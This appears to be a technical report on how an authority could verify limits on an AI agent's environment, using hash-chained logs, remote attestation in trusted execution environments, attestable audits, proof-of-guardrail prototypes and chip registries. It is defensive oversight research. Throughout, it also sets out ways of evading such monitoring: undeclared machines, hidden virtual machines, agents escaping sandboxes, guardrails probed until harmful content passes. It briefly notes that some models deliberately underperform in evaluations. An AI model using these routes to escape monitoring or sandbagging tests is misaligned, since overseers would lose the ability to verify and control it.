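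A modest random sample will usually catch large-scale fabrication. If 10% of a large set of evidence is false and the auditor collects 20 randomly chosen items afresh, the chance of finding at least one false item is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If only 1% is false, the chance falls to about 18%. Because a sample can easily miss rare fabrication, an authority that cares about four limits should collect the evidence for all four itself. Evidence can be collected afresh only for settings that still exist. To check that a past board meeting took place, an auditor would have to ask the people who were supposedly there or look at their calendars.

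A dashboard that updates every day can still rely on old evidence. If an engineer uploads a screenshot of the firewall settings on 3 March and somebody opens the firewall on 4 March, the platform can recalculate the result from the same screenshot every morning until June and show a green tick each time. DeepDelver alleges that most of Delve's integrations were forms for uploading screenshots, which Delve disputes. Anyone who relies on a dashboard needs to know when the platform last read the live setting, and whether a program or a person supplied it.

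### SOC 2 reports as a way into FedRAMP

Federal agencies rely on SOC 2 reports too. FedRAMP describes SOC 2 Type II as the outside framework that agencies use most often for pilot authorizations. It is also one of three accepted starting points for a Class A certificate, the programme's lowest class. The provider must have completed the outside audit within the past 12 months. If a report was finished 11 months ago and covers the three months before that, it describes the system as it was 11 to 14 months ago. The provider may have to add a "bridge letter" covering the time since, but companies normally write those letters themselves.

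FedRAMP requires more than a SOC 2 report. The provider must supply the complete report and "verified audit engagement documentation", which should at least make it harder to invent an auditor. It must also address a set of FedRAMP's own rules and seven Key Security Indicators, including ones on restricting network traffic, logging changes and automating account management. For each rule, the provider has to explain what it does and link to the evidence; FedRAMP usually rejects "see the SOC 2 report" as an answer. FedRAMP also expects the package to include recommended rules that the provider does not meet, so a reviewer can see some of the gaps.

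These additions help more against a vague or irrelevant report than against a false one, because the explanations come from the provider and a check by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor is optional in Class A. FedRAMP has said that Class A holders will get two years, with some flexibility, to reach a higher class, so a service could rely on an outside audit and its provider's own answers for that long. The rules do make the provider responsible for the accuracy of the whole package, including information supplied by an outside tool.

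### A log that shows later changes

A hash-chained log, in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before, makes evidence harder to rewrite. In a toy version with three entries, the company records each day how many outside addresses its firewall permits. Starting from 100, it calculates each day's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 37, adding that day's number and keeping the last three digits.

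| Day | Addresses permitted | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if Tuesday's 5 becomes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 37 × 100 + 2 = 3,702 | 702 | 702 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 37 × 702 + 5 = 25,979 | 979 | 976 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 37 × 979 + 2 = 36,225 | 225 | 114 |

On Tuesday the firewall permitted three addresses too many. If the company later changes the 5 to a 2 and recalculates, the chain is still consistent but ends in 114 instead of 225. Nobody who sees only the new version can tell that it has changed. But if the company sent 225 to the authority on Wednesday evening, the authority can recalculate the chain and see that the log has changed since then. With a copy of each day's fingerprint, the authority could also see that the first mismatch is on Tuesday.

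This toy rule is easy to cheat, because the company could also change Wednesday's number to 113 and the chain would end in 225 again. A real hash function such as SHA-256 prevents this in practice. Public logs of software releases use a related method.

The fingerprints protect only what the company had recorded when it sent them. If it sends one a month, it has up to a month to rewrite the newest entries. If it sent one every day, it could not insert three months of staff checks at the end of an audit period, because the authority would have no fingerprints for them.

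The chain still doesn't reveal entries that were false from the start or never made. If an engineer records two permitted addresses on Tuesday while the firewall permits five, the chain is still valid. The authority can notice a missing daily entry, but it has no reason to expect one at 3 a.m., when somebody opens the firewall for an hour. To catch that, the entries have to come from a system that records every change and that the company can't switch off or edit.

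## Remote attestation: how outsiders can check what a server runs

In remote attestation, hardware signs a report on the software it has loaded. The machine's operator cannot edit this report, so outsiders can use it as evidence. At least two AI services already depend on remote attestation.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that need a larger model than a phone or laptop can run. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service in 2024, nobody but the user can read a request, not even Apple's staff. Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, sells Model Vault Encrypted, a service in which Cohere manages dedicated servers for a customer but cannot see the customer's data. In both services, software on the customer's side checks the server before sending it any data, and sends nothing if the check fails. The user's own device runs this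 check for PCC, and a program called a proxy runs it inside the customer's network for Cohere's servers.

Cohere's servers use trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor that isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the processor encrypts a TEE's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so the machine's administrators see only scrambled data. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect a whole virtual machine this way. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) started on servers that Apple built around its own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. InfoQ (2026) described the Google Cloud deployment as a preview that would grow through the summer while Apple's own servers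 kept running.

### From a key in the chip to a decryption key

The process begins in the factory, where the chipmaker puts into each processor a private key that no program on the machine can read.

When the server starts, the first program to run comes from memory that nobody can rewrite. It hashes the next program, the bootloader, and stores the resulting fingerprint before starting it. The bootloader then does the same for the core of the operating system. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use this chain as their example in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Because each program is hashed before it runs, a tampered bootloader could store a false fingerprint for the operating system but could not prevent its own from being recorded.

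The hardware can fold all these fingerprints into one value, $M$. For each new component $c$, it computes

$$M_{\text{new}} = H(M_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(c)),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Software can add to this value but cannot set it directly, and only a restart returns it to its starting point.

Next, the party that wants to check the server (the verifier) sends it a new random number. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements, the random number and a public key created inside the TEE. Intel calls its version of this report a quote. The random number stops the operator from saving a good report, changing the software and then sending the old report again. The public key stops the operator from forwarding the request to an honest server and passing off its report as coming from another one. The verifier encrypts everything it sends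 afterwards with that public key, and only the honest server has the private key needed to read it.

The verifier then confirms that a genuine chip signed the report by following a chain of certificates from the signature back to the chipmaker. It compares the report's measurements with the reference values for approved software. It also checks security settings, because a TEE in debug mode would let the operator inspect its contents.

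The server receives nothing valuable until it passes the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this could protect a model's weights, which stay encrypted outside the TEE. A separate key service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the TEE's public key and sends it to the TEE. A server with altered software gets no key, so it cannot run the model. In PCC and Model Vault Encrypted, the customer likewise sends the request only after the check succeeds.

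### A worked example with two components

Suppose a server loads an operating system whose fingerprint is 412, then an egress filter whose fingerprint is 268. The filter permits traffic only to the two approved outside addresses. In this example, a toy hash function replaces the real one. It writes the old value followed by the new fingerprint as a six-digit number, divides that number by 997 and keeps the remainder. The value starts at 000.

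| What the server loads | After the operating system | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Both approved components | 000412 gives 412 | 412268 gives 507 |
| A filter that allows a third address (731) | 000412 gives 412 | 412731 gives 970 |
| An altered operating system (905) | 000905 gives 905 | 905268 gives 989 |

A verifier that expects 507 will reject both altered servers. It would also reject a server that loads the approved components in the wrong order, which gives 219.

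Changing one component always changes the final value under this rule. Dividing 1,000 by 997 leaves a remainder of 3, so joining an old value $M$ to a fingerprint $f$ gives the same remainder as $3M + f$. If only $f$ changes, to another number below 997, the remainder changes. The remainder also changes if only $M$ does. The two values of $M$ differ by less than 997, and because 997 is prime, it cannot divide three times that difference.

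As with the toy log of firewall settings, someone can still cheat this rule by changing both components. With SHA-256, they would need around $2^{256}$ attempts to find a second component that fits.

### Background checks and passports

The IETF document describes two ways to organise the check, and Cohere uses both. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the "background check" model for its AMD servers, in which the customer's proxy sends the random number, receives the raw evidence and judges it against the approved values. On Intel servers, Cohere uses the "passport" model. Each server gets a signed token from Intel Trust Authority, a service that Intel runs, and presents it to the proxy. The proxy checks Intel's signature instead of judging the raw evidence itself.

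The passport model would save an authority from having to interpret raw evidence from every type of chip, but the authority would have to trust Intel's service as well as Intel's processors. Intel lets customers check that the service runs unmodified software inside Intel TEEs, but that evidence also depends on Intel's hardware. A token can also be slightly out of date, though this matters little in practice because Cohere's tokens are valid for only a few minutes.

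The background check gives an authority more independence if the authority runs the verifier. Cohere's proxy records its verdict in a token signed with a key that exists only inside the running proxy. If an operator ran the proxy and forwarded that token, the authority would again have to trust the operator.

GPUs need a separate check because they are chips with their own memory, firmware and keys. Even a perfect report from the processor does not show that the GPU is in a safe state. Cohere's check covers the GPU's firmware and driver, and confirms that the GPU started with debugging off and its confidential mode on. Even on the AMD servers, the proxy relies on an NVIDIA service to compare the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. The processor and the GPU also authenticate each other and encrypt the data they exchange.

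Older or simpler accelerators may lack these features. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which the processor's TEE takes exclusive control of the accelerator, but they warn that it is "not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Their design also leaves out the fast links between GPUs. An AI company that spreads one model over 64 GPUs would have many such links, which would need separate checks.

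### What a matching fingerprint stands for

A matching fingerprint does not show that the approved software does what it should. A filter with a hidden third address would pass every daily check if the authority had approved it without reading its code. With attestation, the authority must therefore inspect the software instead of each server, but one inspection can cover a thousand identical machines.

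An authority that reviews the source code also needs to check that the program on the server was compiled from it, because whoever compiles the program can add something that the source does not contain. A reproducible build makes this check possible. The operator publishes the source code with exact build instructions, the authority compiles it independently, and the two results should match bit for bit. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished program. Otherwise, the authority has to analyse the compiled program directly, which is much slower.

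Cohere says its code for the encrypted servers is open source and reproducible. It publishes the approved measurements as signed releases, and on AMD servers the proxy installs a release only if its signature ties it to the expected publisher and a public log. Cohere acknowledges in its *Security Model* that some low-level firmware from the chipmaker and the cloud platform is closed source. Attestation can confirm the firmware's version, but customers cannot read its source code to check what it does.

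Apple relies more on publishing compiled software. It records the measurements of every PCC release in an append-only public log, and the user's device refuses to send a request to a server whose measurements are not in the log. This prevents Apple from quietly running a special version for one person, because anyone could see the extra entry and Apple could not remove it without detection. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of the log entry, or when the related software updates come out if that is sooner, so outsiders may have to wait up to 90 days to examine a version that is already handling requests.

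Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* gives researchers tools to run a slightly modified PCC server on an ordinary Mac, along with source code for some important parts. It also announces rewards of up to $100,000 for a way to run software that attestation does not cover, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, August 2026) reports that an outside researcher earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in PCC.

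An authority could require a similar log without making the software public. The operator would give the authority each release and its source code in confidence, and publish only the fingerprints. Customers and researchers could then confirm that the servers they deal with run a version the authority has received, though they would have to trust the authority's review.

### How long a report stays good

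An attestation report can be fresh while the measurements in it are old. If a server started in September and the authority asks for a report in December, the hardware signs the December random number together with fingerprints from September. The report shows that the approved software loaded and that the server has not restarted with something else, but not that the software has behaved correctly for those three months. An attacker can take over a running program through a bug without changing any file that the hardware measured, so the next report will contain the same fingerprints as the last.

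Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what happens after start-up. Apple lets a PCC server run only code on a signed list that nobody can extend while the server is on, and leaves out the remote login tools that administrators normally use. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs could hardly work under this rule. Its operator would probably let it run any code inside a sandbox (a confined space for untrusted programs) and have the hardware measure the sandbox. The fingerprint would show that the approved sandbox had loaded, but it would not change if the agent later broke out.

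Settings can change after start-up too. The contents list of Apple's security guide for PCC, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes a topic on properties and data files that can change how a server behaves while it is running. An authority should ask about every such setting in an AI company's environment. If the list of permitted addresses were such a setting and the measurements didn't cover it, the operator could add a third address without altering the report.

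A key created inside the TEE can help cover the time between checks. The environment creates a key pair at start-up, includes the public key in its first report and keeps the same pair for as long as it runs. The private key never leaves the TEE, and the hardware destroys it when the environment shuts down. If the environment uses the same key to answer the authority on Monday and on Friday, the operator cannot have shut it down on Wednesday, run different software in it and then restored it. This is much stronger evidence than two separate snapshots, although the agent may have run on another machine on Wednesday.

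Updates also cause difficulty, because even a one-character security fix changes the fingerprint, and the authority must approve a new reference value before the updated server can pass. If the operator issues a fix every two weeks and a review takes three, each version is obsolete before its review ends. The authority would then have to either delay security fixes or accept unreviewed software. A sensible compromise might be to accept emergency fixes provisionally, log them publicly and review them afterwards. Keeping the egress filter as a small, separate component would also help, since the authority could concentrate on changes to the filter and to the software that could bypass it.

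The authority also has to withdraw old reference values. Otherwise an operator could reload last year's version, with a now well-known flaw, and still pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a similar warning about key services that keep releasing keys to retired software.

A report can lose its value without any change to the server. Anyone who steals a signing key can sign false reports about any software, so the chip's maker has to revoke that key's certificate. If researchers find a flaw in a chip's firmware, verifiers should raise the minimum version they accept, and servers with older firmware will then fail until their operators update them. An authority should check for revoked certificates and outdated firmware each time it asks for a report. It should also keep a dated copy of every report, so it can work out which ones to doubt if it later learns when a key leaked.

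### Which of the four limits attestation can cover

Of the company's four limits, attestation can help only with those that the company builds into the measured software.

| Limit | What attestation could cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | An egress filter with the two addresses in its measured settings | A firewall on the host or in the control plane |
| GPUs | A scheduler that refuses to use a sixty-fifth GPU | The cloud provider's quota, and GPUs in other environments |
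| Accounts | A gateway that holds every credential and has no command for creating new ones | Permissions in the control plane, and sign-up pages at the permitted addresses |
| Logs | A logger that numbers and signs each entry with a key from inside the TEE | The storage where the company keeps the entries |

Attestation of an enclave does not cover a network filter that runs outside it. AWS sells isolated environments called Nitro Enclaves, which can communicate only through a tunnel to the host machine. A program on the host forwards their traffic and reads a file that lists the permitted destinations. Because the file is on the host, the enclave's fingerprint does not cover it, even though the list looks like part of the enclave's security. An operator could therefore add a destination without changing the attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that the list may be too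 permissive or out of date.

Moving the list inside the measured software is not quite enough either, because the company controls the network outside the TEE. A filter can check that a packet carries A's address, but the company can deliver that packet to any machine. The filter should therefore also require the receiving machine to prove its identity with a cryptographic key that only A holds. The agent also needs to run without administrator rights, because otherwise it could switch the filter off after start-up.

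Each GPU signs its reports with its own key, so the authority could check the GPU cap by counting the GPUs that report to it. This count gives only a minimum, because it leaves out any GPU that nobody asks to report. The measured scheduler can't establish a maximum either, because the company can use the control plane to start a second copy of the approved environment. Each copy will correctly report that it uses no more than 64 GPUs, while the two together use 128. The cloud provider's records remain better evidence for the cap, though they miss undeclared machines elsewhere.

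The gateway for accounts would work well if the agent had no other way to act on the company's systems. The authority could read the gateway's list of commands, confirm that none creates a user or a key, and then rely on the fingerprint. However, a general command for running scripts as an administrator would let the agent create users and keys anyway.

Attestation could improve the logs most of all. If the logger signs numbered entries inside the TEE, the company cannot change one later without breaking the signature, and gaps in the numbering reveal missing entries. The company can still stop entries from reaching the authority, because whoever controls the host can cut the connection or shut down the environment. The authority should therefore treat silence as a failure, like any missed check. Neither of the two existing services offers a ready model for such a log. PCC, for example, has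 no general-purpose logging, because Apple wanted to keep users' data from leaking through the logs.

### When the owner of the machine is the one being checked

Chipmakers and cloud companies developed TEEs to protect customers from whoever owns the computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host machine and the network, and ask whether the data inside remains secret. An authority that checks an AI company instead wants to know whether the computer's owner is keeping its own software within limits.

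The customer is in a much stronger position than the authority. A hospital that uses an encrypted AI service cares only about the servers that receive its patients' records. It sends those records only to attested servers, so it needn't worry about what else the provider runs. The authority, however, cares about every place where the agent could run, and it has no data that the company needs. The company can therefore show the authority a compliant server and run the agent on another.

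The authority could gain some of the customer's power by controlling a decryption key. If the weights existed only in encrypted form, and a service outside the company's control released the key only to environments with an approved filter, the agent could run nowhere else. But the company normally trained the model itself and still has unencrypted weights from training. For highly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss either destroying the unencrypted copies once the encrypted ones exist or training the model inside a TEE. An authority would find it very hard to confirm that a company had destroyed every copy. Training inside a TEE avoids that problem, but the company would have to plan for attestation before training began.

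Another limitation is that TEEs mainly stop outsiders from looking in, whereas a limit on egress has to stop the software inside from sending data out. The hardware will protect a program that sends all its data to a third address, and attestation will confirm that exactly that program is running. The encryption can also hinder inspectors, who cannot examine a TEE's memory any more than an administrator can. Any way of inspecting the environment, such as the signed log or a program that answers the inspector's test requests, has to be part of the measured software from the start.

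The operator usually writes the software. Cohere can tell customers not to take its word because they can read and rebuild the code. A company with a valuable agent is unlikely to publish everything that surrounds it, but it might show the authority's reviewers the filter, the gateway and the logger, and keep the agent's other software secret. That could work if the reviewers can confirm that the secret software cannot bypass these components. The general design uses a loader that can run many models, so the loader's fingerprint does not identify the model unless the hardware measures the weights too. For a limit on the environment, this is mostly an advantage, since the company can update its model without a new review of the filter.

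### Physical access

The company also has physical access to the hardware. It could take a server to a laboratory and work on it for months, while an outside attacker would have to get past guards and cameras to tamper with it. Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access among the risks that its service does not fully remove. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims only to make an owner's access to a TEE no longer "economically or logically viable", as quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. An attack that is too expensive to be worth one customer's data might still be worthwhile for a company that wants to evade a limit on its most profitable product.

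Researchers showed in 2025 that physical access to a server can undermine its attestation. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks fall outside the threat models of the affected products. This is defensible where cloud customers are concerned, because they can usually rely on the provider to guard its data centres, but an authority has little such assurance when the company it is checking owns the data centre.

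Apple's precautions go further than those the chipmakers promise. For the servers built on its own chips, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, seals each server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Several teams check the servers again when they reach the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. A server receives a certificate only after these checks, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this process.

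On Google Cloud, Apple keeps a ledger of all the hardware in the PCC fleet. It can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation must also rely on chips from at least two independent vendors, so forging the evidence would require defeating more than one vendor's chip. Apple said in June 2026 that it would introduce the full set of protections gradually during the summer preview.

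An authority could adopt Apple's second root of trust, preferably with one chip from a vendor that has no stake in the AI company. Apple also hides users' identities so that an attacker who has compromised one server cannot direct a particular person's requests to it. That defence would not work here, because an AI company decides where its own agent runs and can send it to the compromised server.

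The authority would therefore need some control over the hardware. It could put its own seals on the servers and inspect them without warning, or require the company to run the agent in a data centre owned by someone else. In the second case, the company's staff should not be able to enter alone, and the data centre's owner should have no financial interest in the agent. Either arrangement brings back the site visits that remote attestation was meant to avoid, though an inspector can cover many more servers in a day by checking for broken seals than by examining software.

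## Attestation for auditors and regulators: two prototypes and two feasibility surveys

Apple and Cohere use attestation to assure customers that nobody else can read their data. Two research prototypes use it to support claims about safety. In one, the hardware signs a model's audit score. In the other, it signs a statement that an AI agent's answer went through a safety filter. An authority could adapt both to declared limits, but neither would reveal a machine that a company had not declared.

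### Auditing a model without seeing it

An AI company does not want to give its model's weights to an auditor, and the auditor does not want to give the company the test questions, because the company could train the model to answer them. Users can't tell whether the model they are using is the one the auditor tested. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure for this situation. It works even if none of these parties trusts the owner of the computer it runs on, but all of them have to trust the maker of the TEE.

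The procedure has three steps, each in its own TEE:

1. **Preparation (optional).** If the model is too large for the audit, a TEE shrinks it by storing each weight in fewer bits. The TEE publishes a signed statement with the fingerprints of both versions, which shows that the small one came from the large one.
2. **Audit.** The company sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test, each after checking the TEE's attestation report. The TEE runs the test and publishes one overall score, with a signed report that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test.
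3. **Use.** The company loads the model into a new TEE that answers users. This TEE compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the audit report and shuts down if they differ.

The signed reports go into a public log, and the software that runs in the TEE is public too. Outsiders can therefore see the score and the fingerprints but not the weights or the questions.

Before sending a question, the user's software checks the TEE's attestation report and confirms that it includes the right audit. The answer comes with a new signed report covering the model's fingerprint, the question and the answer. The software then looks for the same fingerprint in the public log. Any change to the weights since the audit would change the fingerprint, so a company that updates its model weekly would need a new audit each week. A user who gets a harmful answer can show the report to a regulator as evidence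 that the audited model gave it.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with a small model, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per weight. They took 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (document summaries) and ToxicChat (messages to a chatbot, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). They ran the prompts in the enclave and in three set-ups without one.

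| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| One GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper's summary puts the cost at 2.2 times that of a CPU (an ordinary processor) and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but only the first figure includes the enclave. That figure compares the enclave with the same four cores outside it. Most of the difference comes from having to rent a machine twice as large, since the enclave was only 10% slower. The second figure compares the four cores without an enclave to the GPU, so it measures the added cost of using a CPU instead of a GPU. By the table's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

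That overhead would be far too expensive for a busy chatbot but matters little for an occasional audit. The typical summary was 38 tokens long, so 500 of them cost about a dollar and take about three hours to write, not counting the time the model takes to read the documents. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in TEEs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

The compression is a more serious problem. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, though the GPU version could also take in longer texts. The preparation step would let a company deploy the full model and present the audit of the compressed one as a good approximation. An audit for dangerous abilities could then miss some that only the full model has. An authority should therefore insist on an audit of the version that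 users get.

A signed score is also only as informative as the test that produced it. Some models deliberately do badly in evaluations, and the hardware would sign their scores too.

To check declared limits, an authority could replace the benchmark with a program that tries to reach a third address or create an access key. When a company runs such a test for the authority, the authority normally can't tell which machine it ran on. If the measured software contained both the test and the agent, the signed result would show that the test ran in the agent's own environment, but it would describe that environment only at the moment of the test.

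### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an AI agent's inputs and outputs and blocks any that break its rules. A developer can advertise a guardrail and then switch it off, and users would have no way to tell. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this.

The developer places an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a TEE, which measures it. The developer then adds the agent, which the TEE does not measure, so its instructions can stay secret. The agent's inputs, outputs and requests to tools all pass through the wrapper. For each answer $r$ to a question $x$, the TEE signs a report that contains the wrapper's measurement and the value

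$$d = H(x, r),$$

where $H$ is a hash function. The user builds the wrapper from its source code to get the reference value, hashes the question and answer, and compares both results with the report.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the check caught every change. This confirms that the cryptography works as designed, but in these tests they did not try to get harmful content past a running guardrail.

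Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25% to 38% slower, and the paper reports an average of 34%. Signing each report took another tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the cheapest suitable one without a TEE. That comes to about $138 a month, which is trivial for a company that rents 64 GPUs.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the proof as "proof of safety". One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and the rest would get through with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also practise against it until something harmful passes. The wrapper may also have a bug that lets the agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. To reduce that risk, they suggest letting developers add only text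 instructions to the wrapper, not programs.

The prototype ran Llama Guard on an outside service that the wrapper contacted over the internet, so the user has to trust that service as well. And when Jin and colleagues demonstrated the agent on the messaging app Telegram, the signed report covered the answer but not the question. A dishonest developer could therefore have sent a user the agent's answer to somebody else's question, with a genuine proof attached.

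Like other safeguards, a declared limit can be in force without being adequate, but its adequacy is easier to judge. An inspector can read an egress filter that permits two addresses and work out what it will block, while nobody can list everything that Llama Guard will let through.

### Is attestation ready for regulators?

Two surveys by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rate how close attestation is to practical use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers mechanisms built into or around chips, and *Beyond Training*, which followed five months later, covers the governance of models in use. Both use a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative.

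| Survey | Form of attestation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, April 2026 | Attesting what runs on AI chips, to a standard suitable for governance | Requires R&D |
| Hardware, April 2026 | Remote attestation with a licence that the chip must renew, built on commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Hardware, April 2026 | The same, but able to resist a determined adversary | Requires R&D |
| Models in use, September 2026 | Attesting that a model answered from inside a TEE | Near-term |
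| Models in use, September 2026 | A certificate for each answer that names the question, the model and the TEE | Requires R&D |

In the hardware survey, Ansari is cautious mainly because TEEs on GPUs did not yet cover groups of GPUs working together, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Attackers can also learn secrets from a TEE's power use and timing. Ansari is more optimistic in *Beyond Training* because the components are already on sale. The obstacle is that AI companies have not built these components into their products, and Ansari estimates that a near-term mechanism would take two to three years.

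The ratings conflict less than they seem to, because the hardware survey assesses whether attestation would be good enough for governance, whereas *Beyond Training* assesses whether the technology exists commercially and rates its resistance to cheating separately. An authority that expects some operators to cheat should give more weight to the hardware survey. The "requires R&D" rating for certificates for individual answers seems reasonable even though the two prototypes produce something close to them, because one prototype ran a small model and the other attested only the wrapper around a model that ran elsewhere.

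The two surveys have the same author, so they are not independent opinions. For *Beyond Training*, a second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one step on the other two. The ratings of resistance to cheating look rougher. Ansari rates attestation adequate against a deployer with medium capability and partly effective against one with a state's resources, which seems plausible. But Ansari does not rate it adequate against a deployer with low capability, who should be the easiest of the three to stop.

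Ansari also checked whether customers of the main AI services can get attestation, based on the companies' documentation as of 22 May 2026. Google rents out confidential virtual machines and runs an attestation service, but does not offer attested answers from Gemini through Vertex AI, its platform for developers. AWS has Nitro Enclaves, but Bedrock, its service for using AI models, does not offer attestation. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any confidential service for running their models. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI because it largely resells OpenAI's models, so the survey does not show what Microsoft offers. At the four companies surveyed, an authority could not have relied on attestation already offered to customers.

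### The privacy argument for TEEs

Gloria Z wrote *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* as a fellow in the technical governance programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The essay does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views. It argues that society can have both private AI and protection against misuse, because an authority can check how software handles people's messages without reading them.

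For example, the attested software could pass every prompt through a classifier that looks for misuse and send suspicious prompts to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do about them. It could also write a summary of the computing power used to a log that reveals tampering. To enforce age limits, the software could admit only users with a cryptographic proof of age from an outside identity checker. Gloria Z adds that outsiders could use the same method to check that a government was not using AI for surveillance.

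The practical argument for TEEs is that companies already have a reason to improve them. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company called Tinfoil have designed private AI services around confidential virtual machines, and an auditor's check would closely resemble the one that their users' apps perform. An authority could build on that work instead of waiting for chips with built-in governance mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

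But commercial demand will only partly meet regulators' needs. As Gloria Z acknowledges, a company gains little by defending its service against extreme adversaries, and a regulator's adversary may be the company itself. Even ordinary mistakes can make attestation worthless. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it heavily emphasised settings that could change the software's behaviour without changing its measurement.

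Gloria Z considers trust in the chipmakers the hardest part to accept, because anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce a valid report for a machine that does not exist. This is a bigger worry for a treaty between rival states than for a regulator checking a company that buys its chips from NVIDIA. It would also matter for a regulator checking Google, which designs some of its own AI chips.

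### A hundred compliant machines and twenty others

Gloria Z describes three things to verify about a company's declarations: that they are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nothing is missing. Attestation can help a great deal with accuracy and rule-following, but much less with completeness.

Suppose a company declares 100 machines, and every day all of them send valid reports showing that the approved egress filter has loaded. The company also runs the same agent, without the filter, on 20 identical machines it has not declared. The authority sees a perfect record, although a sixth of the company's machines have no filter. Reporting more often would not reveal the undeclared machines, and neither would surprise checks if the authority picks machines from the company's list.

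A declared machine can hide work too, because whoever controls the host can start a second, unmonitored virtual machine next to the attested one. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second. If the company secretly uses 1% of this computing power, it reaches $10^{24}$ operations, a limit on training in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{100 \times 10^{15}} = 10^7 \text{ seconds},$$

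or about 116 days.

A limit on an agent's environment is harder to verify than a limit on training. Running an existing agent takes far less computing power than training a new one, so a single undeclared machine with eight GPUs might be enough, and the agent could do harm on its first day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) deals with the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Methods that work at that scale could easily miss the 160 GPUs in this example.

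### Counting the chips

An authority could look for the 20 machines by checking the company's declaration against chip manufacturers' records. If the records show that the company bought 960 GPUs and it has declared 800, the company has to explain the other 160. Ansari rates such a chip registry as near-term. One advantage is that very few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen worldwide made chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer.

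The registry works only if every chip has an identity that is hard to copy and somebody records each sale, resale and disposal. A printed serial number is easy to move to another chip, so a secret key inside the chip would be better. Chips sold before the registry began would need a separate count. The registry would show who owns a chip but not who rents it, so the authority would still need cloud providers' billing records, which Ansari considers usable now.

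The company may say that the 160 GPUs are spares. This claim is fairly easy to check, because AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of stacking unused chips on a table, where anyone can see that they are not operating. The authority could then seal them in a storeroom.

For chips that are running, the registry would have to record what they are doing. A simple register that lists each job's model name and size gives weak assurance because a company can make one large job look like several small ones. A detailed register contains everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data and settings, so an inspector can rerun part of it and compare the results. Gloria Z suggests similar spot checks for models in use, with the rerun inside a TEE to keep users' data private.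 These checks could expose a false entry, but they cannot test a job that the company never entered. The authority could find such a job only by comparing the declared jobs with independent measurements of the chips' activity.

### Checking where the chips are

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometres is at most

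$$d = \frac{300\,t}{2}.$$

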